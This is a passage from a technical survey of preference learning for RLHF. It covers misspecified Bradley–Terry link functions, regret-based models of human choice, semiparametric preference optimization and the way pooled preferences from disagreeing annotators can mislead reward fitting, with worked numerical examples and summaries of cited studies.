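| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had smaller margins than the two datasets that emphasize safety but much higher connectivity to the test responses, and it did better than both. But PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and still slightly outperformed HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. The results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to show how much each quantity contributes. The true rewards are unknown, so the margins in the table come from the fitted ones. A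 developer can therefore estimate connectivity before collecting any labels, but not the margin.

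## What happens when the assumed link function is wrong?

The error bounds for fitted rewards assume that the judge's choices follow a logistic link exactly. If she has one hidden reward and a single increasing link governs all her choices, but that link isn't logistic, a learner that assumes it is will get the sizes of the reward gaps wrong, however much data it has. This is harmless when the best policy depends only on the order of the rewards, but when outcomes are uncertain, it can make the learner choose the wrong policy.

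### Finding the best response to one prompt

If the link function F is strictly increasing and F(0) = 1/2, the best response to a prompt is the Condorcet winner, meaning it is preferred to each other response more than half the time. A learner that compares all the responses directly can therefore find it without knowing F.

The learner can also compare every response with the same opponent. A response with a higher reward beats that opponent more often, so its log-odds of winning are also higher. The fitted logistic rewards are therefore in the right order, though the gaps between them may be wrong.

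*InfAlign* (2024) deliberately discards the size of the gaps between rewards. It replaces the reward of each response with that response's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the responses that the reference policy gives to the same prompt. Any strictly increasing distortion of the rewards leaves these ranks unchanged. But the ranks preserve only the order of the rewards, so they can't be used to make a decision that depends on the gaps.

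### A good gamble that looks bad

Suppose a gamble pays 4 with probability 0.36 and −2 otherwise, while the safe alternative always pays 0. The gamble is the better choice because its expected value is 0.36 × 4 − 0.64 × 2 = 0.16. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with c = 1, except that 10% of her labels are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their Atari judges. The learner doesn't know about the random labels and fits a plain logistic curve to comparisons with the safe outcome.

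| Outcome | True reward | Chance of beating the safe outcome, no random labels | Chance with 10% random labels | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 4 | 0.982 | 0.934 | 2.65 |
| Loss | −2 | 0.119 | 0.157 | −1.68 |

With the fitted rewards, the gamble appears to be worth 0.36 × 2.65 − 0.64 × 1.68 = −0.12, so the learner turns it down, and more comparisons would only make the learner more confident in that choice.

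The random labels shrink the larger reward gap by 34% and the smaller one by 16%. Shrinking both by the same factor would have done no harm, because the choice between the gamble and the safe outcome depends only on the ratio of the gaps. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 times as far from the safe outcome as the loss is. The true ratio is 2, so the gamble is the better choice, but the fitted ratio of 1.58 makes the safe outcome look better.

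### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove what a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong. Suppose the judge picks item a over item b with probability p and the fitted model gives this choice probability q. The KL divergence for the pair is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q = p. Their Theorem 5.2 shows that the expected training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average of this divergence, weighted by how often the data compare each pair. With unlimited data, the fit is therefore the closest available Bradley–Terry model to the true choice probabilities.

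When the model is wrong, the answer depends on which pairs the judge compares. The following datasets from the gamble example are all unlimited and come from the same judge.

| Pairs compared | Fitted win | Fitted loss | Apparent value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with win, safe with loss | 2.65 | −1.68 | −0.12 |
| All three pairs equally often | 2.25 | −1.48 | −0.13 |
| Win with safe, win with loss | 2.65 | −0.25 | 0.79 |
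| Loss with safe, loss with win | 1.22 | −1.68 | −0.64 |

All four datasets would give rewards of 4 and −2 with the correct link, but with the wrong one, the gamble looks anything from terrible to excellent, depending on the dataset. The third dataset leads to the right choice only by luck.

A model can fit the data well even when its link is wrong. In the three rows with only two pairs, the fitted model reproduces the observed probabilities perfectly, because two gaps can always match two probabilities. The error shows only when the comparisons form a loop. In the second row, the fitted model predicts that the win beats the loss 97.7% of the time, but the true figure is 94.8%.

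The wrong link can even misorder responses to a single prompt if they are connected to the baseline through different chains of comparisons. Suppose the same judge compares response A, worth 4, directly with a baseline worth 0. She compares response B, worth 3.5, only with response C, worth 1.75, and compares C with the baseline. The fit shrinks A's gap of 4 to 2.65, but it shrinks each of the two 1.75 gaps between B and the baseline only to 1.49. B's fitted reward is therefore 2.99, which ranks it above A, even though A would win 61% of direct comparisons with B.

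Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them exactly, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted reward was roughly as close to its target as with unaltered data. The root-mean-square error was 0.07 for the altered data and 0.10 for the unaltered data. But the average error in the preference probabilities was 6.6 percentage points for the altered data, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. The reward errors confirm that the fit converges to the closest model. The experiment doesn't show that a wrong model is harmless, because Pukdee and colleagues designed the alteration to leave the target reward unchanged.

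*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for preference learning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. These guarantees include extra terms for the remaining approximation error.

### When the data fit exactly

Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly if and only if the odds that a beats b always have the form h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h. Here a and b are any two responses to the same prompt, and the odds are the probability that the data contain a as the winner and b as the loser, divided by the probability of the reverse.

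One way to meet the condition is to draw the winning and losing responses independently for each prompt. Developers do this when they take the "good" response from a strong model and the "bad" one from a weak model. The reward that fits is then

r(y) = log(probability that the winner is y / probability that the loser is y).

If the strong model gives a response 4% of the time and the weak model gives it 1% of the time, the response's reward is log 4, or about 1.39. Conversely, any set of preference probabilities that follows the Bradley–Terry model matches the probabilities of some dataset of this independent kind.

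An exact fit therefore doesn't prove that the reward measures what anyone values. In the example with two models, no judge compared any responses, and the reward shows only which model a response probably came from. A policy that maximizes this reward may reproduce a trait of the strong model's responses that is unrelated to quality.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest doubting the Bradley–Terry model when the two responses in a pair depend strongly on each other, for example when someone writes the good response by editing the bad one. Statistical tests for this dependence exist, but they are hard to apply to data as complex as text.

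### Less variance, same target

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish a wrong preference model from a reward model that is too limited to represent the true reward. Either can lead to a worse policy. As a remedy, they first train a second, more flexible model to predict the judge's choices. They then take the ordinary loss, subtract the expected loss under the second model on the labelled pairs, and add the expected loss under that model on new pairs from the reference policy. If the learner knows the reference policy, the subtracted and added terms cancel on average but make the estimate less variable.

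Ye and colleagues prove that their method reduces both the error in the estimated parameters and the policy's shortfall in reward when the model is wrong. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, judges preferred their policy's responses to those of nine other methods 53–98% of the time. But because the extra terms cancel on average, the method still converges to the same closest Bradley–Terry model, so in the gamble example it would still reach the wrong answer, but with fewer comparisons.

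### When a correct ranking is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, even if its reward gaps are inaccurate. They call such a model *order-consistent*. They assume only that judges are right at least half the time and become more accurate as the true reward gap grows. The true order is then the best possible prediction of the judges' labels, so training a model to agree with those labels should teach it the true order.

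The formal guarantee is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. It is better than a coin toss only if the model agrees with more than about 98% of the labels. No model can do that when judges make mistakes in 5% of comparisons, because it can't predict which labels will be wrong.

Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing the classifier the opposing response, and use its log-odds as the reward. For a given prompt, a better response wins more often against a random opponent, so this score also ranks responses correctly under any increasing link.

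A comparison of the Bradley–Terry model with classifiers covered more than 12,000 runs with six language models. Each method picked a response out of 500, and its score was the reward that existing reward models gave that response. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and classifiers did better when the labels were noisier. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped, mainly when responses to the same prompt were very similar.

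The simulated judges in these experiments preferred the better response with probability σ(β × reward gap), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1/β. The experiments therefore don't test a wrong link, and the classifiers' advantage must have another cause, perhaps that they cope better with limited, noisy data.

The order-consistency argument is sound for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, which is what the experiments measured. It also holds for contextual bandits, which Sun and colleagues mention, if the policy can choose the response to each prompt separately. It doesn't hold for the gamble, or when improving one response makes another worse. It also doesn't cover the usual KL-penalized training. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best penalized policy gives the top response 67% of the time. If the reward model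 estimates the rewards as 0, 1 and 1.1, the order is still right, but that share falls to 45%.

### Measuring gaps without knowing the link

A learner that needs the gaps can sometimes recover them without knowing the link. In the gamble example, suppose the judge also compares the outcomes with a new one that pays 2. She prefers the safe outcome to the loss, the new outcome to the safe one, and the win to the new outcome, each 84.3% of the time. Under any strictly increasing link, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so the win is twice as far from the safe outcome as the loss is, and the gamble is worth taking.

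Without the new outcome, the link would matter. With a different increasing link, rewards of 3 and −2 would fit the three original outcomes just as well, and the gamble would be worth −0.2. This is why Wang and colleagues could prove that the best policy may be undetermined when two links are possible.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a general version of this result. Suppose two reward functions fit the same data with different links. Each gap under one must then be an increasing function m of the same gap under the other. For any three responses, the gap between the first and third is the sum of the two smaller gaps, whichever reward function we use. So m must satisfy

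m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions that do this are straight lines through zero, so the two reward functions have the same relative gaps. The proof needs at least three responses and comparisons that include almost every combination of a gap u with a small gap v. Different combinations can come from different prompts, because all prompts share the link.

### Fitting the policy and the link together

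Kallus applies this to language models by fitting a policy directly. As in DPO, each response is scored by the log ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The difference between two responses' scores, which Kallus calls the *index*, stands in for their reward gap. DPO assumes that the probability of the judge preferring one response to the other is a logistic function of the index, while Kallus allows any increasing function.

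The data can't determine the scale of the rewards, so Kallus limits the KL divergence instead of setting a penalty strength β. The best policy within the limit is the same whatever the scale.

He proposes three methods:

| Method | How it deals with the unknown link | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood | Converges to the best policy, at no known rate |
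| OSPO | Estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar indices, then maximizes the likelihood | Error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n for simple policy classes |
| RSPO | Ranks whole pairs by index, so that pairs where the judge picked the second response rank above pairs where she picked the first | About 1/√n for simple classes, but slower than OSPO for comparable complex ones |

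OSPO achieves its convergence rate because small errors in the estimated curve affect the policy only through their squares. For one class of complex policies, its error shrinks like n^(−1/4) and RSPO's like n^(−1/12). Halving the error would take 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO.

The guarantees still need strong assumptions. All pairs must share one link, and the choice must depend only on the reward difference. If each pair can have its own link, the data are again only ordinal, and Kallus doubts that this is enough to identify the best policy in a flexible class. The class must also contain the best policy within the KL limit. If it doesn't, each method approaches its own best approximation, and the theorems don't limit how bad that approximation is. The dataset must also cover the pairs that the reference policy would produce.

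Kallus tested the methods on 1,000 simulated comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, and varied how far the link function departed from the logistic curve. At the most extreme setting, the judge picked the better response about 51% of the time for a reward gap of 0.5, 75% for a gap of 1.5 and 99% for a gap of 2.5. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link became less logistic, DPO got worse, while OSPO did best throughout. PSPO was less accurate but changed little. RSPO lost much of its advantage at the extreme settings because its practical version trains with a logistic loss, which the theorem doesn't cover.

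A test on a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, with an existing reward model providing the true reward, gave similar results. DPO again got worse as the link became less logistic. This time RSPO was more stable than the other two new methods, OSPO and PSPO. With only four repetitions, the test is weak evidence about which of the three is best.

### Improving a policy without measuring gaps

Sign-SZPO, the method of Zhang and Ying that has the judge compare batches by their average returns, never estimates a gap. It works as follows:

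1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Collect a batch of trajectories from the old policy and another from the changed policy, and ask the judge which batch has the higher average return.
3. Repeat this N times and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the changed policy wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

For a small step, the change in value is approximately the step size times the slope in that direction. The sign of this change therefore shows which direction increases the value, and the average of many such steps points towards higher value.

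Batches make the sign reliable when outcomes are uncertain. In the gamble example, the judge with 10% random labels prefers a single play of the gamble to the safe outcome only 44% of the time, but she prefers the average of two plays 51.2% of the time and the average of four plays 52.0%. With either average, the majority vote favours the gamble, although detecting such small margins reliably takes about 7,300 comparisons with two plays and 2,500 with four.

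The method still requires an increasing link that is smooth and has a positive slope at zero, and a policy whose value changes smoothly with its parameters. The judge must also be able to assess the average return of a batch. Under these conditions, Zhang and Ying prove a bound for a policy drawn at random from those that the method passes through during training. The expected slope of the value at that policy is at most about

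√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of policy parameters, H is the length of a trajectory, T is the number of updates, and F′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε_D, is the threshold described earlier for batches of D trajectories, which is at most about H/√D.

Halving this bound takes 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many comparisons per update, and batches 16 times as large. The result also guarantees only a *stationary* policy, one that no small change would noticeably improve, so a very different policy could still be much better.

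Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots with logistic and linear judges. The table gives the average returns of the final policies over 50 runs. Online DPO, the reward model, and Zhang and Ying's earlier link-inverting method all assumed a logistic judge.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
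| Earlier method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the judge became linear, Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points on each robot, while the earlier method lost 388 and 248. But the wrong link may not explain all of the earlier method's loss. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy the judge prefers, assumes no link, yet its return also changed, falling by more than 400 on Hopper. Changing the link probably also changed how noisy the judge was. The reward model did badly even when its link was correct, so it must have had other problems.

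The experiments used one comparison per update and one trajectory per policy instead of large batches. Zhang and Ying explain that this was enough because the robots' movements were mostly deterministic. The results therefore don't show how well Sign-SZPO works when outcomes are as uncertain as the gamble's.

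## Do human choices track summed reward?

The models so far assume that a judge comparing two segments adds up the hidden reward in each and tends to pick the one with the larger sum. Knox and colleagues doubt this, because someone watching a short clip of driving may care about where the car is heading as well as what has already happened to it. They propose that people instead compare *regret*, the amount by which the actions in a segment fall short of the best available actions.

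### Summed reward and regret

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, a car about to crash escapes with only a scrape. They expect most people to prefer the second clip. But if the only rewards are penalties for hitting things, the first clip's rewards sum to 0 and the second's to a negative number, so a judge who adds up rewards favors the first.

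Write S(A) for the sum of the rewards in segment A. With a logistic link σ, the summed-reward model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ((S(A) − S(B))/c).

Regret needs two more quantities. Let V\*(s) be the value of the best policy from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the best policy afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum, over its steps, of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), and the regret model is

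P(A preferred to B) = σ((regret(B) − regret(A))/c).

If every action has a certain result, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret(A) = V\*(start) − S(A) − V\*(end).

To put numbers on the two clips, suppose that a scrape costs 5, a crash costs 100, and nothing else earns or costs anything.

| Clip | V\*(start) | Summed reward | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
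| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 1, a judge who adds up rewards prefers the first segment 99.3% of the time, while a judge who compares regret almost never does. The two models agree when both segments are complete runs from the same start and nothing is random, because the start values are then equal and the end values are zero.

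When chance matters, regret depends on how good a decision was at the time and ignores luck. For the coffee robot, the lounge route is worth 2.2 on average and the hall route 2. Taking the lounge route therefore has no regret, even when the lounge is crowded, and taking the hall route has a regret of 0.2. With c = 1, the judge prefers a crowded lounge trip to a hall trip 55% of the time, although the lounge trip returns −1 and the hall trip 2. Similarly, she would count buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if the ticket won.

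### Why regret identifies the best policies

Theorem 3.1 of Knox and colleagues' paper shows that regret-based choices identify the set of optimal policies even if the judge makes no errors. The learner sees unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of some fixed length. The judge doesn't have to follow the logistic link. She only has to prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and to split her choices evenly when the regrets are equal. The proof goes as follows:

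1. An optimal action adds no regret, and any other action adds some. A segment therefore has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal.
2. Every state has at least one optimal action, so segments with zero regret exist. No segment can have less, so these are the ones the judge ranks highest.
3. The actions that appear in the highest-ranked segments are exactly the optimal actions in each state.
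4. A policy is optimal exactly when it uses only these actions. Any reward function that reproduces the judge's choices must therefore have the same optimal policies as the hidden reward.

For the coffee robot, lowering the return of a crowded trip from −1 to −10 doesn't change the order of the returns, so an error-free judge who adds up rewards gives the same answers. A judge who compares regret gives different answers, because the hall trip now has no regret and the lounge trip has a regret of 1.6. Her answers would also identify the best policy in the safe-or-risky example. The theorem holds even if the discount factor is unknown and the runs differ in length. When lengths differ, a constant added to every step can mislead a learner that fits summed rewards.

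However, the theorem only identifies policies that are optimal in every state. If the judge makes no errors, their choices still reveal only the order of the regrets, which may not be enough to find the best available policy when none is optimal in every state. In the earlier example of two models and three prompts, the order would show that leaving a dangerous medical error uncorrected is worse than missing either of the slight improvements, but not whether it is worse than missing both.

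The theorem also assumes that the judge can already recognize good decisions, because V\* is the value of the best policy, which the learner is still trying to find. For the coffee robot, she has to know how often the lounge is crowded. If she thinks it is crowded 30% of the time instead of 20%, she will value the lounge route at 1.8 and prefer the hall, and the learner will copy her mistake however many comparisons it collects. A judge who adds up rewards only has to say how good each trip was, and the robot can learn for itself how often the lounge is crowded. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is less realistic where people have less expertise.

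### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. The instructions presented rewards as dollar amounts and described the goal as making the most money. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the run. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1 and a roadblock took away $1.

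Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, so the results describe roughly the third of participants who understood the game best. The experimenters chose the rewards, which let them calculate every sum and regret. The study therefore shows how people turn a reward they have been taught into choices, which may differ from how they express their own preferences.

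The next table gives each model's average loss on held-out comparisons. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically assigned to the participant's actual choice.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted choices better than summed reward did, but neither model came close to predicting them all. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the comparison more informative but also means the losses don't represent ordinary pairs.

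The last model in the table gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the summed reward and the value of the final state. The regret model corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and the summed-reward model to 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the value of where the van ended up almost as much weight as the money it made on the way, but they subtracted only about half the value of where it had started.

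Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers from their Atari judges. Adding such an allowance here, with its size fitted to the data, didn't improve any of the three models. The screening had probably already removed most of the careless participants.

Knox and colleagues then fitted a reward function with each model and calculated the best policy for that function. Fitting the regret model is harder because V\* changes whenever the estimated reward changes, so they approximated V\* by taking the highest value among a fixed set of policies. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

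The summed-reward model would have done much worse without a second round of data, which Knox and colleagues collected solely to help it. With only the first round, it produced policies worse than moving at random, while the regret model's policies were near-optimal. The second round included pairs of segments that ended at different times, which can reveal the constant that comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine. Part of regret's advantage in the first round may therefore come from the choice of pairs rather than from how people think.

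Nothing in the delivery grid is random, so the study can't show whether people disregard luck, as Theorem 3.1 requires when outcomes are uncertain. A judge who counted the value of the final state but also gave credit for good luck would fit the delivery data equally well, and the theorem wouldn't apply to her choices in a risky task.

### Fitting regret as if it were reward

Most learners assume summed reward, so what do they learn from a judge who compares regret? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that the fitted function is the *optimal advantage*,

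A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is the regret of a single action with its sign changed. The learner then treats this function as a reward and looks for the policy with the highest total.

If the fit is perfect, this mistake is harmless. In every state, optimal actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. The highest possible total is therefore 0 for any discount factor, and only a policy that always takes an optimal action achieves it. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, averaged over the possible next states. Using it as the reward can even speed up learning, because each action's immediate score reflects its later consequences. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

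The trouble comes from errors in the fit, especially in the constant that comparisons of equal-length segments can't determine. Suppose a van is one step from its goal and every step has a reward of −1. Driving to the goal has an advantage of 0. Driving away has an advantage of −2, because it adds a step out and a step back. Driving back then has an advantage of 0. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step, driving away scores −0.5 and driving back scores 1.5. Each round trip then adds 1 to the total, so a learner that maximizes the total will drive back and forth forever. A learner that takes the action with the highest fitted score in each state will still drive to the goal.

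Conversely, if every loop has a negative total, the learner will end the task as soon as it can, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the fitted function in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which way was better in 73 of those.

One partial remedy is to include comparisons with segments that continue after the task has ended, where every further step earns 0. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting the highest score in each state would make it exactly 0, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if the judge had been adding up rewards.

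They also use their result to reinterpret how language models are trained. Developers usually treat each reply as a separate task, even in a long conversation, and so ignore all later turns. If annotators choose by regret, their choices already take the later turns into account, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct. This could explain why the method works, but it isn't evidence that annotators think ahead this way. When annotators compare replies to the same prompt and no later turn matters, the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions.

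### Contrastive preference learning

A learner that accepts the regret model can skip the reward altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a version of reinforcement learning in which the policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The number α sets the size of the bonus. In this version, the best policy satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s),

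so the advantage of an action can be read off from its probability. Substituting this into the regret model, with α log π(a|s) as the score of a step, gives the loss

−log σ(total score of the chosen segment − total score of the rejected segment),

where the totals discount later steps.

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons, much as DPO does. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state. The troublesome constant also disappears, because a policy's probabilities in each state must sum to 1, and adding the same nonzero number to every log-probability would change that sum.

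Given unlimited human choices that follow the regret model, the method recovers the optimal policy. This policy is optimal for reward plus a bonus for variety, so it still takes worse actions some of the time, though less often as α shrinks. The learner must also know the discount factor the judge has in mind, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to communicate.

The method was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. When the policy could read the positions of objects directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the method did better on five of the six tasks than one that first fits a reward. When the policy had to work from images, the two methods did about equally well, but the new one trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. In all these tests, a program calculated the labels from regret, so the results show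 that the method works when choices follow regret, but not whether people choose that way.

The tests with human labels were much smaller, with 100 or 500 comparisons for each dataset, and gave mixed results. On one dataset of a hopping robot, the method scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that fit a reward. On one dataset of a walking robot, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest the walking-robot labels may not follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also builds on the regret-based loss.

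### Changing how people choose

Developers can try to make people's choices fit the preference model, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with similar delivery grids. Some participants saw each segment's summed reward or regret on the screen while they chose. Others were trained to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. For a third group, only the question changed. "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage choices by summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage choices by regret.

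The table gives the share of choices that an error-free version of the target model predicts correctly, first for the control group and then for the intervention group.

| Intervention | People per group | Target: summed reward | Target: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
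| Different question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantities had large effects, but it requires knowing the reward in advance, so it only proves that people's choices can be influenced. Training is more practical, and it worked for both models in the original game, but training in regret had no effect once people moved to a new game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in summed reward, and they rated their ability to calculate the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7), but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8).

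In all four experiments, regret predicted more of the control groups' choices than summed reward did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the original study, though it comes from an overlapping team and nearly the same game. It also helps explain why it was harder to shift people's choices towards regret, since people who already lean towards it can't shift as far.

Training people in summed reward made their choices fit that model much better, but the rewards fitted to those choices led to comparatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what summed-reward choices can reveal about rewards. Training people in regret did improve the policies, and so did both changes to the question.

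A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. It tested two questions with ten people per group, and neither produced a significant shift towards its target. One was the earlier question about better decision-making. The other, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count the outcome, including any luck, but it significantly moved them towards regret instead. With groups this small, a few unusual participants could account for much of a difference. The significance tests also compare individual choices, although choices by the same person are probably related.

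### Repeated judgments, ties and odds

Whichever quantity people compare, the Bradley–Terry model's simplest prediction is that a person who sees the same close pair twice will sometimes change her mind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this with chatbot responses. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

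If a judge independently picks the better response with probability P each time, her two answers agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to P = 0.80, or a gap of 1.4 noise units. The "much better" pairs correspond to a gap of about 1.7 and the "slightly better" pairs to about 0.9. These figures are rough because the formula treats all pairs in a group as equally close and ignores the option of answering "about the same", which would count as a change of mind.

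The results are consistent with people being less consistent when the gap is small, but with only 75 judgments, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The results also don't favor the logistic link over any other. Because consistency was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. But the inconsistent pairs are also useful to a learner that needs the sizes of the gaps, because near-even choices show that a gap is small.

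Ties are a second complication. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas and could call a pair equal. Two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time and picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a side. The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so the learner has to drop them or count each as half a win for both items, and the choice affects the fitted reward gap. If one item gets 40 wins, 10 losses and 50 ties against another, dropping the ties gives a gap of 1.4 noise units, while splitting them gives 0.6.

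The sharpest test is whether odds multiply along a chain. In the earlier example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. If A really beats C only 80% of the time, a researcher would need about 175 comparisons of each of the three pairs to detect the difference at two standard errors. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per pair, so researchers have to pool evidence across many sets of three responses.

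Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop pooled tests of this kind to detect cycles among groups of items. They write that analysts rarely check the assumption that one score per item explains all the comparisons, although violations are common. When they applied their tests to real data, they found substantial cycles that earlier analyses had missed. Such cycles are evidence against any model with a single reward and an increasing link, including Bradley–Terry.

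Language models that act as judges fail a similar test. Any increasing link implies strong stochastic transitivity among single items, the rule about winning margins described earlier. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, which no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain. The models' choices may not resemble people's, but a developer who fits one reward to a language model's judgments relies on an assumption that failed in all of these tests.

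## What is recovered when people disagree or no single reward exists?

A group's combined choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's choices follow it exactly. Most datasets pool many people's choices without recording who made them. When those people have different rewards, the pooled choices can favor a response with a lower average reward, and sometimes no single reward fits the choices.

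### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose 70% of people value response A over response B by 1, and the other 30% value B over A by 4, with c = 1 for everyone. On average, B is better by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But when a random person compares the two, she picks A with probability

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

The pooled comparisons therefore favor A about 52% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them puts A ahead by 0.069.

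This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. The minority already picks B 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the data. If the minority valued B over A by 40 instead of 4, A would still win 51.2% of the comparisons. With a linear link, the pooled share would depend only on the average gap, so it would favor B. More noise also helps because it moves the gaps to a straighter part of the curve, and at c = 2, A wins only 47% of the time.

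When outcomes were uncertain, a policy could also win often and still earn less, but the learner could convert each pair's probability into a reward difference before averaging. It can't do that when people disagree, because the data are already averaged over people. If everyone valued A over B by 0.069, the pooled choices would be the same as in the 70/30 example, but A would be the better response. No method can distinguish these two populations using only anonymous comparisons of A and B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that such pairs of populations exist for every nonlinear link.

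*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is, what day it is or which instructions she received. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

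### Borda count

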